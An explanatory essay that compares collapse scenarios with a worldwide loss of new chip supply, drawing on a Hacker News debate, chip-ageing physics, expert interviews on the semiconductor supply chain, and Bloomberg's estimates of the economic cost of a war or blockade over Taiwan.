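# Losing Industrial Capacity: Collapse Scenarios Compared with a Shortage of Chips

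## The loss of industrial capacity and the argument about chips

Industrial capacity is the plant, energy, materials, skilled people and organisation that a society needs to make goods. Wars, blackouts and political breakdowns have destroyed parts of it in many places, which have usually rebuilt with outside help. People who study global catastrophes worry about a loss that covers so many countries at once that nobody outside can send spare parts. Here, "collapse" means a large, lasting loss of industrial capacity, and of the institutions that run it, across many countries. Nuclear war could cause a collapse, and perhaps so could a long power failure or a pandemic bad enough to keep most workers at home.

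Computer chips matter to this subject because so many industries use them and so few places make the best ones. Chip scarcity is a severe or total loss of new semiconductor supply while the rest of industry survives. Some people fear it as a disaster in its own right. Others think this fear is misplaced, because an event big enough to end chipmaking everywhere would do worse damage elsewhere. Whether they are right depends on how industries rely on one another, how fast a society uses up what it already has, and how long the losses last.

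### What capacity consists of

Statisticians use the word "capacity" more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines it as the greatest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming that enough inputs are available to run the equipment. Statisticians calculate it by dividing output by the fraction of capacity that factories are using, which they get from surveys. If the production index is 100 and factories are running at 80 percent, capacity is 100/0.8, or 125. If the electricity then failed and stayed off, output would drop to roughly zero, but capacity would still be 125 because the definition assumes that electricity is available.

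That narrower meaning is reasonable for tracking an ordinary recession, but it leaves out most of the trouble in a catastrophe, so the broader meaning includes energy, people and organisation. Industrial output is what industry actually makes in a period. The Federal Reserve (2026) counts manufacturing, mining, and electric and gas utilities, and leaves out farming, though farming depends heavily on all of them. Output can fall by much more than the share of plant destroyed, because a steelworks with undamaged furnaces but no power makes no steel.

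Food production depends on fertiliser and refined fuel, and producing both depends on electricity. Electric pumps and controls move oil and gas out of the ground and through the refineries. Refineries turn crude oil into diesel for tractors, ships and the trucks that carry the harvest to cities. Natural gas supplies the hydrogen for ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser. Refineries and gas plants also remove sulphur from fuel, and the sulphur goes into the acid that turns phosphate rock into fertiliser.

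The chain of failures can also prevent the grid's repair, because the repair needs things that only a working grid can deliver. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) traces how this might happen in a severe pandemic. Sick or frightened staff stay away from the electricity companies, so small faults go unrepaired. Supply and demand drift out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few people remain to restart them. Telephones, water and fuel extraction fail next, along with the transport that would have brought replacement parts for the grid. This is a hypothetical scenario with a causal diagram, so it establishes a possible route but not how often someone would interrupt it.

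The war in Iran has strained the lower half of the chain in 2026. About 30 percent of the world's exports of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, cited in S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger 'severe' food price crisis* (2026). In *The Clock Is Ticking*, the FAO's chief economist, Torero Cullen, put the fall in tanker traffic at more than 95 percent. On 20 May the agency warned of a severe food price crisis within six to twelve months. The delay occurs because farmers who spread less fertiliser in one season harvest less at the end of it, and Torero Cullen expected their choices to affect food output through 2027. FAO's *Global Agrifood Implications of the 2026 Conflict in the Middle East* (2026) notes that expensive oil can also affect food supplies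 by tempting producers to turn crops into biofuel.

Torero Cullen also saw no alternative supply that could respond, which looks too bleak for nitrogen. In September, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (Glauber and Arita, 2026) found urea and ammonia prices returning to pre-war levels. Phosphate stayed scarce and expensive because of sulphur. In mid-October, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) reported that a UN official was still warning of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless Washington and Tehran agreed within weeks on a plan to let fertiliser through. At the end of that month, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) reported analysts' warnings of smaller harvests. One blocked sea lane can therefore threaten crops thousands of kilometres away, although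 the market can absorb part of the disruption. It could absorb less if the other suppliers were also in trouble.

Sulphur is a bottleneck in this episode, an input that few places make and many other industries cannot work without. Vaccines also had a bottleneck, according to *Globally Critical Infrastructure* (Kallenborn and Willis, 2025). Two Pfizer plants, in Puurs in Belgium and Kalamazoo in Michigan, by the company's account together made 100 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine a month and shipped to 166 countries.

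### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the grain in silos or the computers on desks. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the loaves baked in a day or the chips made in a year. If a flow is lost, the existing stock remains but is no longer replaced.

Next year's stock of machines is this year's stock times (1 − *d*), plus the machines industry makes during the year, where *d* is the share that wears out each year. The stock holds steady when new production equals *d* times the stock. If production stops altogether, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *d*)^*t*. If *d* were 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, 90 percent of the machines would still work after one year, a little over half after six years, and about 35 percent after ten.

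Food is different because people eat the stock, and Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the world holds only a few months of it. Grids store very little electricity compared with what they deliver. If production stopped, trouble would therefore begin within seconds for electricity and within months for food, while the stock of computers already in use would decline over years. This difference in speed is a large part of the reason for ranking a chip shortage as less severe than a grid failure.

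A chip shortage would stop some production long before existing machines failed. Carmakers and makers of medical equipment need new chips for new products, and they would stop when their stocks ran out. Another user in the Hacker News discussion that the argument about chips comes from made the related point that dishwashers and cars usually break down for reasons other than a failed chip, so the world needs a steady supply of chips even if the chips themselves last.

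Factories are also a stock that needs continual upkeep. The Federal Reserve's statisticians similarly treat plant as a stock of assets that yields a flow of services. Plant can deteriorate even when idle. A medical laboratory worker in the same discussion described a blood-clotting analyser that the lab had shut down correctly and stored as a spare. When the staff needed it a few months later, the washing fluid had dried and set solid inside the valves. Repair would have cost too much, so the lab scrapped it. This anecdote proves little about steelworks, but it shows how a country can lose the capacity of a plant that nobody bombed.

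### Three degrees of loss

Kallenborn and Willis suggest grading failures of vital infrastructure by intensity, geographic extent, and whether the effects last months or less, years, decades, or centuries or more. No single measure is enough. They note that losing satellite positioning for a fraction of a second might not matter, whereas permanently losing a quarter of the Suez or Panama canal's capacity could have immense economic effects. For the argument about chips, a coarser scale of three degrees is enough.

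The mildest scenario is a disruption that ends within months. On 14 March 2025 a substation near Havana broke down and the fault spread, cutting off power to all of Cuba, about 10 million people, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The grid recovered but failed again six months later because of a fault at a power plant. In a disruption, most of the equipment and people are still there, and stocks cover part of the gap while crews make repairs.

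In a deep loss, war or disaster has destroyed industrial plant, or killed or scattered the people who ran it, but enough survives at home or abroad to make replacements. Repair takes years. For example, manufacturers build many large power transformers to order, and Denkenberger and colleagues put the wait at months, and in some cases years. Countries that rebuilt after heavy bombing had losses of this kind.

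Collapse lasts for generations. The society can no longer make the parts for its own repair, and its experienced workers eventually die, taking with them much tacit knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Even so, a collapse need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "irreversible civilizational collapse" for the case in which humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, a definition that works for any cause. The paper adds that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technology.

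Whether a loss progresses to a more severe degree often depends on whether repairs are finished before stocks run out. Three weeks without power across one island is a disruption. If a whole continent's grid needed two years of repairs and the food ran out after a few months, many of the people needed for the repairs would be hungry, on the move or dead. The initial damage to the equipment might be of the same type in both cases.

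### Where the argument came from

In May 2025 the engineer LaurieWired posted a thought experiment on X (formerly Twitter) about what would happen if, from some day onward, "no further silicon designs ever get manufactured". The post described the slow failure of the world's existing computers over the next thirty years. A reader submitted it to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *What if humanity forgot how to make CPUs?* (a CPU is a computer's main processor).

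One of the first commenters there, vardump, thought that civilisation as it now exists would end if it lost the ability to make processors, and suggested more research into making small batches of chips cheaply from simple inputs. By 13 May, Legend2440 had disagreed, arguing that whatever nuclear war or social breakdown led to that point was a greater concern. Legend2440 explained, "Massive industrial manufacturing systems don't shut down for nothing."

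Others in the thread made similar points. The user spencerflem could not think of a situation in which the whole world lost the ability to make any processor without having a far bigger problem. Another user, kimixa, argued that if nobody managed to reproduce even 1970s silicon technology in thirty years, something so bad must have happened that chips would hardly be anyone's concern.

LaurieWired told a different critic that the post was only a thought experiment. That seems fair, and it means that Legend2440's comment did not refute the post, which assumed that the chips were gone. The comment addressed what could cause that in the real world. The cause still matters to anyone deciding what to prepare for, because it determines what else survives. A world that lost its chip factories but kept its farms, ports and power stations would have little in common with one that lost them all in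 the same month.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Factories in many countries can make chips of some kind, so only a vast event could end chipmaking everywhere.
2. An event that vast would do greater harm by other routes, such as hunger, disease and violence, than through the lack of chips.
3. People who want to limit the harm should therefore put their effort into preventing the event and into recovery capacity: the stocks, skills, plans and institutions that let a society restore production after a catastrophe.

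The first premise depends on the distinction between leading-edge chips, which manufacturers make with the newest processes, and mature chips, which they make with older processes that many more companies have mastered. The user rcxdude claimed that thousands of factories could make some sort of processor, and that hundreds could make one usable in a personal computer, though not a fast one. According to another user, kimixa, small factories around the world still work at about 180 nanometres, a process generation from around the turn of the century, and a decent processor is possible at that size. These claims come from an online argument, and neither user gave a source. The broad point doesn't depend on exact numbers, but it does require "chipmaking" to mean chipmaking of any kind, since leading-edge production is far more concentrated.

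The second premise is that the event causing the loss of chips would be worse than the loss itself, even if losing chips would be very bad. The best support for this is the risk of running out of food. Denkenberger and colleagues expect that, with current preparations, stored food would probably run out before industry was working again, which would be a more urgent problem for a city than losing its computers.

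The conclusion that the greater harm deserves the greater effort also depends on an assumption Legend2440 left unstated, that effort spent on the greater harm does at least as much good as effort spent on the lesser one. Denkenberger and colleagues compare preparing for the loss of industry with research on the safety of advanced AI. They rank the two by the good each extra dollar does, because the size of a danger alone does not settle where the money should go.

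The argument could fail in two ways. First, chip loss might itself start a collapse, so the second premise would have cause and effect reversed. Several users in the thread pointed out that the most important chips are in power systems, factories and transport equipment, not desktop computers. If the controllers in those systems failed and nobody could replace them, the chain from electricity to food might break even without a war or plague. The laboratory worker with the ruined analyser doubted this, arguing that generators are big coils of copper and that operators in the 1950s balanced the grid by hand.

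The other possibility is that a much smaller event could remove most of the world's chips without ending chipmaking. The first premise is about every factory in the world, so it would still be true if the world lost nine-tenths of its chip supply. In that case, the shortage of chips might account for most of the damage. A war over Taiwan is the usual example, and a user called Animats raised it. Others mentioned the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and the chance that a long slump could bankrupt the few firms with the know-how. Vardump suggested that the ability to make chips could decay over centuries without any single event causing it.

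## If no new chips were ever made

LaurieWired's post describes a world in which every chip factory suddenly stops and stays shut, while farms, ports, steelworks and power stations carry on. This scenario tests whether losing chips alone could bring down the rest of industry. For a fair test, the loss has to cover every kind of chip, including memory, sensors and the small controllers inside machines. If only microprocessors disappeared, engineers could build computers from simpler chips, as they did with the VAX-11/780, a 1970s minicomputer that had no microprocessor.

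### Thirty years, step by step

The post took stock one, three, seven, fifteen and thirty years after the last chip.

After one year, almost nothing would have worn out, but buyers would already be competing for the remaining chips. The post predicted that high-end hardware would quickly be worth its weight in gold. For *Assessment of Vulnerability to Disruptions to the Supply of Semiconductors*, Newkirk, Samaras and colleagues interviewed 21 semiconductor experts, who expected existing grids, data centres, transport and defence systems to run for years because chips are durable and owners keep spares. The main loss would be new products and infrastructure. The experts were considering disruptions that people would eventually work around, so their estimate of years should not be extended to decades.

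The age at which a chip is normally replaced is a poor guide to how long it can last. Data centres retire graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, after roughly three years because better ones have come out. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of reusing such hardware, found Nvidia's V100 selling second-hand for $60, about 99 percent below its original price, though the cards can still run a large language model. France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its GPUs heavily for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

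Some servers fail early, and their surroundings affect how many do. Microsoft sealed servers in a nitrogen-filled capsule under the sea, and fewer than 1 percent failed in two years. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) gives this as about an eighth of the failure rate on land, which implies that fewer than about 8 percent of ordinary servers fail in the same time. Microsoft credited the nitrogen and the absence of people knocking cables loose. Operators who could never buy another server would have good reason to copy both conditions.

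At seven years the post turned to the controllers in cars, the small computers that manage functions such as the engine. The best support for worrying at that point is the finding by Babu, Hu and colleagues, in *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), that chips become much more likely to fail after seven to ten years of operation. But they also say that designers of car chips have to plan for more than fifteen years, and the age of American cars supports this. The average car or light truck there was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). Garages do replace failed controllers, though, and after the cut-off they would have to take the replacements from scrapped cars. China's cars average under seven years old, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026), so its fleet would start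 with more life left. But newer cars carry denser chips, which age faster, and Babu and colleagues report that car chips in hot climates are already ageing faster than expected.

In the post's scenario, hard drives are dead by fifteen years and the internet has broken into private networks and satellite links. The drives would probably last longer than that. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analyzes daily records of 504,624 drives at the storage company Backblaze. Over about two million drive-years, 31,881 drives failed or looked so likely to fail that staff removed them, a rate of 1.6 percent a year. The paper uses these records to model how long eight drive models would last if they entered service in 2026. The table compares its results with a cruder estimate for American cars, which assumes that no new cars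 are built and that owners keep scrapping 4.5 percent of the remaining cars each year, the rate S&P Global Mobility reported.

| Share still in use after | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre hard drives (Amer and Long's models) | 90–98% | 73–94% | 52–90% |
| US cars and light trucks (constant 4.5% scrappage) | 79% | 63% | 50% |

The fifteen-year ranges for drives are wide because the records include hardly any drives that old. Only 2 percent of the recorded operating time comes from drives over eight years old, and Amer and Long warn that the result depends heavily on whether failure rates keep falling. The car figures could be too high or too low, because old cars break down more often but owners who couldn't get a replacement would repair cars they now scrap.

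Average failure rates also hide bad batches. One Seagate model in Backblaze's fleet lost 2.7 percent of its drives in 2012, 5.4 percent in 2013 and 47.2 percent in 2014. Any organisation that had standardised on that model would have been badly affected in 2014, even if the world's stock of drives was healthy overall.

LaurieWired's own reply to a critic weakens the prediction about the internet. The critic asked where the privileged would find equipment for private links if nobody could make any, and LaurieWired answered that a few hundred working systems, kept switched off in storage, could keep a backbone running. If so, a smaller and slower shared internet could survive too. Satellite links seem a worse fallback, because satellites have limited lives and their replacements would need chips.

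In the post's scenario, after thirty years long-term storage has moved entirely to optical discs, and only vintage machines survive in people's homes. The post predicted that old computers such as the Commodore 64 would last longest because their chips have large features, which wear out more slowly.

### Electromigration and Black's equation

When current flows through a metal wire, the electrons pass some of their momentum to the metal's atoms. In a chip's very thin wires, this push is strong enough to move atoms slowly along the wire, a process engineers call electromigration. Atoms leave the end where electrons enter, the cathode, and pile up at the other end, the anode. After years, a gap at the cathode can break the wire, or a bump at the anode can touch a neighbouring wire and cause a short circuit.

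Engineers usually estimate a wire's life with Black's equation:

MTTF = (*A* / *J*^*n*) × exp(*E* / *kT*)

- MTTF is the mean time to failure.
- *A* is a constant that depends on the metal and the wire's cross-section.
- *J* is the current density, the current divided by the cross-section of the wire.
- *n* is an exponent found by experiment, between 1 and 2 for copper.
- *E* is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs to move, between 0.8 and 1.2 electronvolts for copper.
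- *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.
- *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).

The copper values come from Babu and colleagues. Because *T* sits inside an exponential, a modest amount of cooling buys a lot of time. Take a wire at 80 °C (353 K) and cool it to 60 °C (333 K), with the same current. *A* and *J* cancel, and the new lifetime divided by the old one is

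exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/333 − 1/353)].

The bracketed temperature term is 0.00017, and dividing it by *k* gives about 1.97. With *E* at 1.0, the wire lasts e^1.97, or about 7, times as long. Across the range of *E* for copper, it lasts about 5 to 11 times as long.

If the current density also falls by a fifth, to 0.8*J*, lifetime rises by a factor of (1/0.8)^*n*, which is 1.25 if *n* is 1 and 1.56 if *n* is 2. Together the two changes make the wire last 6 to 17 times as long. Designers typically aim for a median lifetime of ten years, according to *Electromigration-Aware Architecture for Modern Microprocessors* (2020). A wire that only just met that target at 80 °C would last 60 years or more after both changes.

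Running a chip more slowly and at a lower voltage cuts both the current and the heat. Owners would surely do this if no new chips were made. Most office computers could run at half speed without their users losing much. Electromigration stops when a chip is off because no current flows, so LaurieWired's spares in a cupboard would keep.

The equation is only a rough guide. Manufacturers fit it to tests that last hours at high heat and current, then extrapolate to years. *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems* (Sapatnekar, 2026) describes known errors. In a wire with several segments, the one nearest the cathode can break first even if it carries less current than the next. Very short wires may never fail, because the displaced atoms build up a stress that balances the push of the electrons. Engineers also tend to count a wire as failed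 when its resistance rises by 10 percent, but a chip's power network has enough parallel paths to keep working well past that point.

Computers also fail for reasons other than electromigration. Charges trapped in a transistor's insulating layer change the voltage at which it switches, and the insulation can eventually break down. Cheaper parts often fail sooner than the chip does. A collector of old computers said in the Hacker News thread that problems start at about ten to fifteen years, when capacitors leak and resistors drift out of specification. Another user thought the post's claim that the Motorola 68000, a processor from 1979, could last more than 10,000 years came from a general estimate for chips of the 1960s and 1970s, and pointed out that some chips of that era are known to fail early. Vintage machines might well outlast everything else, but their owners would have to keep repairing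 them.

### The chips that matter most

A substation controller that works today will probably work next year, but a hospital needs a new pacemaker for the next patient.

Newkirk and colleagues asked each expert to rate the loss of various chips on a scale from mildly disruptive (minor problems after months without supply) to catastrophic (a complete shutdown). The experts' ratings differed by sector.

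| Sector | Chips the experts saw as most critical |
|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Analogue chips, which handle power and continuous signals, and cheap standard chips |
| Defence | Cheap standard chips, high-speed communications, memory |
| Computing | High-performance processors, with wide exposure to other types |
| Experts covering several sectors | Standard chips, high-speed communications, memory, high-performance processors |

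The experts rated the disruption to the grid and to civil aviation about equally. There were few experts, each chose which chips to discuss, and the published ratings have no separate group for water or health. Even so, three of the four rows include cheap standard chips such as microcontrollers, the small self-contained computers that run a pump, a valve or a car window.

In the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers ran short of low-priced microcontrollers, and by Nikkei Asia's account the industry built 7.7 million fewer cars than the year before. Experts told Newkirk and colleagues that a vehicle contains 1,500 to 3,000 electronic components, of which five or six are expensive main processors. Other costly equipment also depends on cheap parts. One expert estimated that a single AI training server contains 30,000 ordinary components. A data-centre operator knew exactly who made the processors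 but could not name the makers of the parts in the power supplies.

*Vulnerabilities in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an OECD working paper, finds a similar pattern across whole economies. It traces dependence on imported chips largely to transport equipment, machinery and other manufacturing in the United States and most of Europe, and to the electronics industry in most of Asia.

Phones and data centres would decline sooner, because owners replace them more often and their newest chips have the finest wires. Losing them would be expensive and would force many businesses to close. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, the US disaster agency, estimates that a sudden outage costs $130 per person per day for computing and communications, and $182 for power. A slow decline in the number of phones would do less harm, because people would share and repair them, and go back to landlines where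 they could.

Medicine would suffer more than its small share of the chip market suggests. Medical devices accounted for only $5.1 billion of chip demand in 2020, but Newkirk and colleagues note that glucose monitors give people with type 1 diabetes an extra 1.4 years of healthy life on average. Patients would use up the stock of sensors within months. Waterworks are more like the grid. Their equipment lasts, but pumps and chemical dosing rely on controllers that would eventually need replacing.

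Nobody knows how many spares exist. A defence expert in the same study found that dealers' online inventories listed three times as many of one part as its manufacturer had ever built. Many of those listings must have been duplicates or fakes.

### What a restart would need

The post's scenario excludes restarting chip production, but in reality people would start trying on the first day. Their chances would depend mostly on which chips they wanted to make.

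*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that chipmaking involves more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The most advanced chips, at 7 nanometres and below, also need ASML's lithography machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for the machines' mirrors, and executives told Nikkei Asia that a new optical partner would need five to ten years of joint work to get even initial results.

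Many more companies can make mature chips, which do not need those machines. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the concentration of the industry, reproduces a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at 130 nanometres and five at 22 or 20. Each company may have several plants, so the number of factories is larger, but the count does not support the "thousands" that one user claimed in the Hacker News thread. The US government also has small chip plants outside the commercial market, at Sandia National Laboratories and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work at 90 to 350 nanometres (*Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs*, 2022).

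Chips made with older processes can still do many useful jobs. Intel made its first Pentium 4 processors, with 42 million transistors each, on a 180-nanometre process. A computer with such a processor can browse simple web pages, keep accounts and control a factory, although it could not train a modern AI model. The same process is good enough for the controllers in cars and substations.

A government laboratory could supply hospitals and grid operators with essential parts, but it could not make enough chips to keep car factories open. "It doesn't matter if you can make one perfect chip," a government expert told Newkirk and colleagues, because the economy needs chips in huge numbers. They roughly estimate that the computing industry alone used 28 billion devices in 2023.

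Mature plants have bottlenecks too. Every chip factory handles corrosive chemicals and ultrapure water through valves and tubes made of special plastics, and Nikkei Asia found only a few suppliers able to meet the standard. One company, Rotarex of Luxembourg, has close to 80 percent of the market for the valves on the industry's gas cylinders. Some executives thought a newcomer would need 10 to 20 years to pass all the tests and certifications. In an emergency, governments could waive much of that paperwork, and plants could accept more defective chips, but somebody would still have to learn to make the valves.

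People disagree most about how easily chipmaking knowledge could be recovered. A user called bgnn, who works in the industry, said in the thread that virtually everything is known down to about 28 nanometres, and that engineers could recover quickly from the loss of any one company. Another user, NoMoreNicksLeft, answered that no single person knows the whole sequence, and that companies leave many techniques undocumented because experienced workers can train new ones. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) similarly argues that even older processes need a massive amount of tacit knowledge and that an older type of plant takes years to start. Both sides could be right, since bgnn was describing a case where thousands of engineers still worked at other companies.

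Estimates of how fast a company can copy or move production come mainly from the interviews by Newkirk and colleagues:

- An engineer could move a simple chip at 45 nanometres to another plant in two or three weeks.
- Redesigning a complex chip for a different process took about 18 months, or two to three years if the original came from another company's process.
- One government expert thought a new plant for old types of chip could be running within 18 months. A design expert gave about two years for replacing leading-edge capacity, though the government expert warned of the engineering talent it would need.

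All the estimates for the larger changes were three years or less. They depend on someone still selling the machines, chemicals and wafers, so they are a fair guide only if those suppliers survive. Testing takes much of the time. In civil aviation, certifying a computing chip takes about three years, though an authority with no other source of chips would presumably accept less testing.

China spent heavily on a domestic chip industry, but the share of its demand met by local production rose only from 12.7 percent to 16.7 percent in the decade to 2021. Chinese firms were competing with better foreign chips and trying to reach the frontier, so their slow gains are weak evidence of how quickly a world in urgent need of chips could expand production of old designs. They do suggest that firms need more than money to gain the necessary experience.

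If the suppliers were also gone, engineers would have to retrace much of the industry's history. One critic of the post counted 32 years from the first transistor in 1947 to the Motorola 68000 in 1979, and argued that people who already knew it could be done would be quicker. That seems right to me for the science, but less certain for the purity of materials, which improved through many small steps. In the milder case, where the suppliers survive, small-scale production of mature chips within two or three years looks realistic, as does a supply large enough for carmakers some years later. Both would arrive well before the post's fifteenth year.

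### Would civilisation survive?

The strongest case that losing chips would end civilisation as it is starts with the size of the population. In the 1970s the world had about four billion people. It now has more than eight billion, and their food and medicines move through ports, warehouses and payment systems that run on computers. The old methods are no longer available as a fallback, because banks and railways have closed their paper systems, the clerks have retired, and few factories still make electromechanical switches. The commenter vardump doubted that society still knew how to do things as it did fifty years ago. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, says that without access to chips Europe cannot maintain its medical, defence or other critical industries. The machine tools that would make replacement equipment also contain chips.

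One reason to think people could manage without new chips is that people in the 1970s had power grids, antibiotics, jet airliners and telephones. A return to that technology would not erase what people have learned since, such as how to produce better crop varieties and vaccines. The change would also be gradual, because existing chips would fail over decades. Many machines use processors for convenience, and one engineer in the thread knew of products that could do their main job without a processor, because early versions had none. Companies still make vacuum tubes, which were used before transistors, for musical amplifiers.

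The disagreement is about speed. If equipment failed at the rate at which Americans scrap cars, industry would need to replace about 4.5 percent of it each year with versions that use fewer chips or none. That is a normal pace. Americans registered more than 16 million new vehicles in 2024, about 5.5 percent of the 289 million in use. The first few years would be difficult because factories would not yet have new designs. Even in good conditions, a carmaker takes six to eight months to change a design to work around one missing chip. Some equipment also has no older version to go back to. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries mostly feed the grid through power electronics, so a country that relied on them would have to build different power stations.

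On this evidence people would probably manage, but with fewer goods and worse medicine, and some patients who depend on electronic devices would die. The weakest part of that judgement is its assumption that failures would be spread evenly over the years, since Backblaze's Seagate drives did not fail evenly. A grid operator with hundreds of identical controllers could lose many of them in one summer, and if the spares ran out, the blackout would cut off the fuel, water and fertiliser that the rest of the economy needs. Owners could reduce that risk cheaply while chips were still on sale by buying controllers from more than one maker and keeping manual controls in working order.

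## A war over Taiwan that cuts off its chips

A war over Taiwan could plausibly cut off more than half of the world's best chips, though it is hard to name a cause that would permanently end all chipmaking. Taiwan's factories make 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data, and 31 percent of the less advanced ones, according to a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimate of what a conflict would cost. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force.

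This is the case that could most easily defeat Legend2440's argument, because the shortage itself might do most of the damage.

The economists modelled several scenarios for the next five years, including a Chinese invasion that draws in the United States and an air and sea blockade meant to force Taiwan to submit. In both, the damage spreads through chip shortages, lost trade and panic in financial markets.

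### From missing chips to lost output

In the blockade, nothing leaves Taiwan, so the world loses Taiwan's 62 and 31 percent shares. In the war, China also stops exporting its own chips, removing another 32 percent of the world's capacity for mature chips. Fighting interrupts shipping and cuts off Taiwanese materials and packaging (enclosing a finished chip and adding its external connections), so factories in other countries make fewer chips too.

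The economists then assume that every industry using chips cuts its output in line with its chip supply. In a blockade, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60 percent, and output of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In a war, output outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for cars and home electronics. China keeps its own chips at home, so its manufacturers lose only 30 percent of their chip supply.

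The car industry is an example of how this reduces GDP. Suppose a country outside China has factories that sell $100 billion worth of cars a year. The country's figures are invented, except for the 65 percent.

1. In the war, Taiwan's 31 percent and China's 32 percent of mature chips disappear. Disruption elsewhere brings the shortfall to about 65 percent.
2. Car output falls by the same share, so the factories lose $65 billion of sales.
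3. If each dollar of cars uses 10 cents of metal, metal producers lose $6.5 billion of orders. If they also buy 20 cents of metal from one another for each dollar they sell, the loss grows to 6.5 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …), which is 6.5/0.8, or about $8.1 billion.
4. GDP counts value added, meaning sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs. If carmakers add 30 cents of value per dollar of sales and metal producers 25 cents, GDP falls by $19.5 billion plus $2 billion.

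Carmakers also buy glass, tyres and seats, so the full loss would be larger. Economists calculate the loss across all industries with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The textbook formula is Δ*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ Δ*d*, where Δ*x* is the total loss of output, *I* is the identity matrix, *A* holds the purchases per dollar of output, and Δ*d* lists the orders each industry loses directly. In the metal example, Δ*d* is 6.5 and *A* is 0.2.

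Bloomberg's economists model trade sanctions as tariffs. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely, and America's allies put 50 percent tariffs on China. In the blockade scenario, trade between the United States and China faces 50 percent tariffs, and the allies' tariffs on China are 25 percent. China retaliates in proportion. The war also closes part of the port capacity of China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. The economists use data on the goods that pass through 1,380 ports to trace which trade the closures would hold up.

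An industry might lose both its chips and its export customers. Adding the two losses together would count some of the same output twice, so the economists keep only the larger shock for each industry. If lost exports alone would have cut car output by 20 percent, they use only the 65 percent cut from the chip shortage.

The financial shock is a jump in the VIX, an index of how much turbulence investors expect in American share prices. The VIX rises by five standard deviations in the war scenario, about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by two in the blockade scenario. A model fitted to past data, in which each country's economy depends on its own recent past and on other countries' economies, converts the rise into lost GDP.

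### The results

In the war, the world loses about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of its output.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

Taiwan's 40 percent loss is an assumption based on losses in other modern wars. South Korea would lose 23 percent, Japan 14.7, the European Union 10.9, India 8 and Britain 6.1. Later Bloomberg figures, reported in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026), put Germany's loss at about 14 percent and France's at 6.5. They also put the world's loss a little lower than before, at more than 8 percent.

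These losses would be larger than those of the 2007–09 financial crisis or the pandemic, but the world would still have about nine-tenths of its output. At recent growth rates of a little over 3 percent a year, that is roughly what it produced three years earlier. Taiwan would lose much of its industrial capacity, while most other countries would have factories idle for lack of parts.

The shortage of chips accounts for much of the total. The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* divides South Korea's loss into 15.5 points from semiconductors, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance. By that count, chips cause about two-thirds of the damage in a country next to the fighting. This probably overstates the share due to chips, because when an industry loses both its exports and its chips, its whole loss is counted under the larger cause. Protecting the chip supply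 would therefore save South Korea less than 15.5 points. In the blockade, where there is little or no fighting, Bloomberg's economists attribute the loss largely to chips.

GDP also leaves out the people killed. A war between the United States and China would kill soldiers and civilians even without a chip shortage, and a full comparison of harms would have to count those deaths.

### Is the assumption about chips too harsh?

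The estimated loss depends almost entirely on the assumption that output falls in proportion to chip supply. Industries that use chips directly produce only 5.3 percent of the world's value added, so that would be the direct loss if all of them stopped. The economists estimate a total loss of more than 15 percent in that extreme version of the war, with about two-thirds of it coming from suppliers, trade and finance.

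Bloomberg's company analysts offer a check on the rule, and they expect less damage for some products. They estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million vehicles at risk in 2026 at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen. That is up to about 15 percent of the roughly 13 million vehicles the three companies build each year, compared with the 30 percent assumed for a blockade. The analysts expect personal computer revenue to fall by 30 to 40 percent, with the loss limited because Intel makes most of the processors and could fill part of the gap. Smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 percent once shops have sold their stock.

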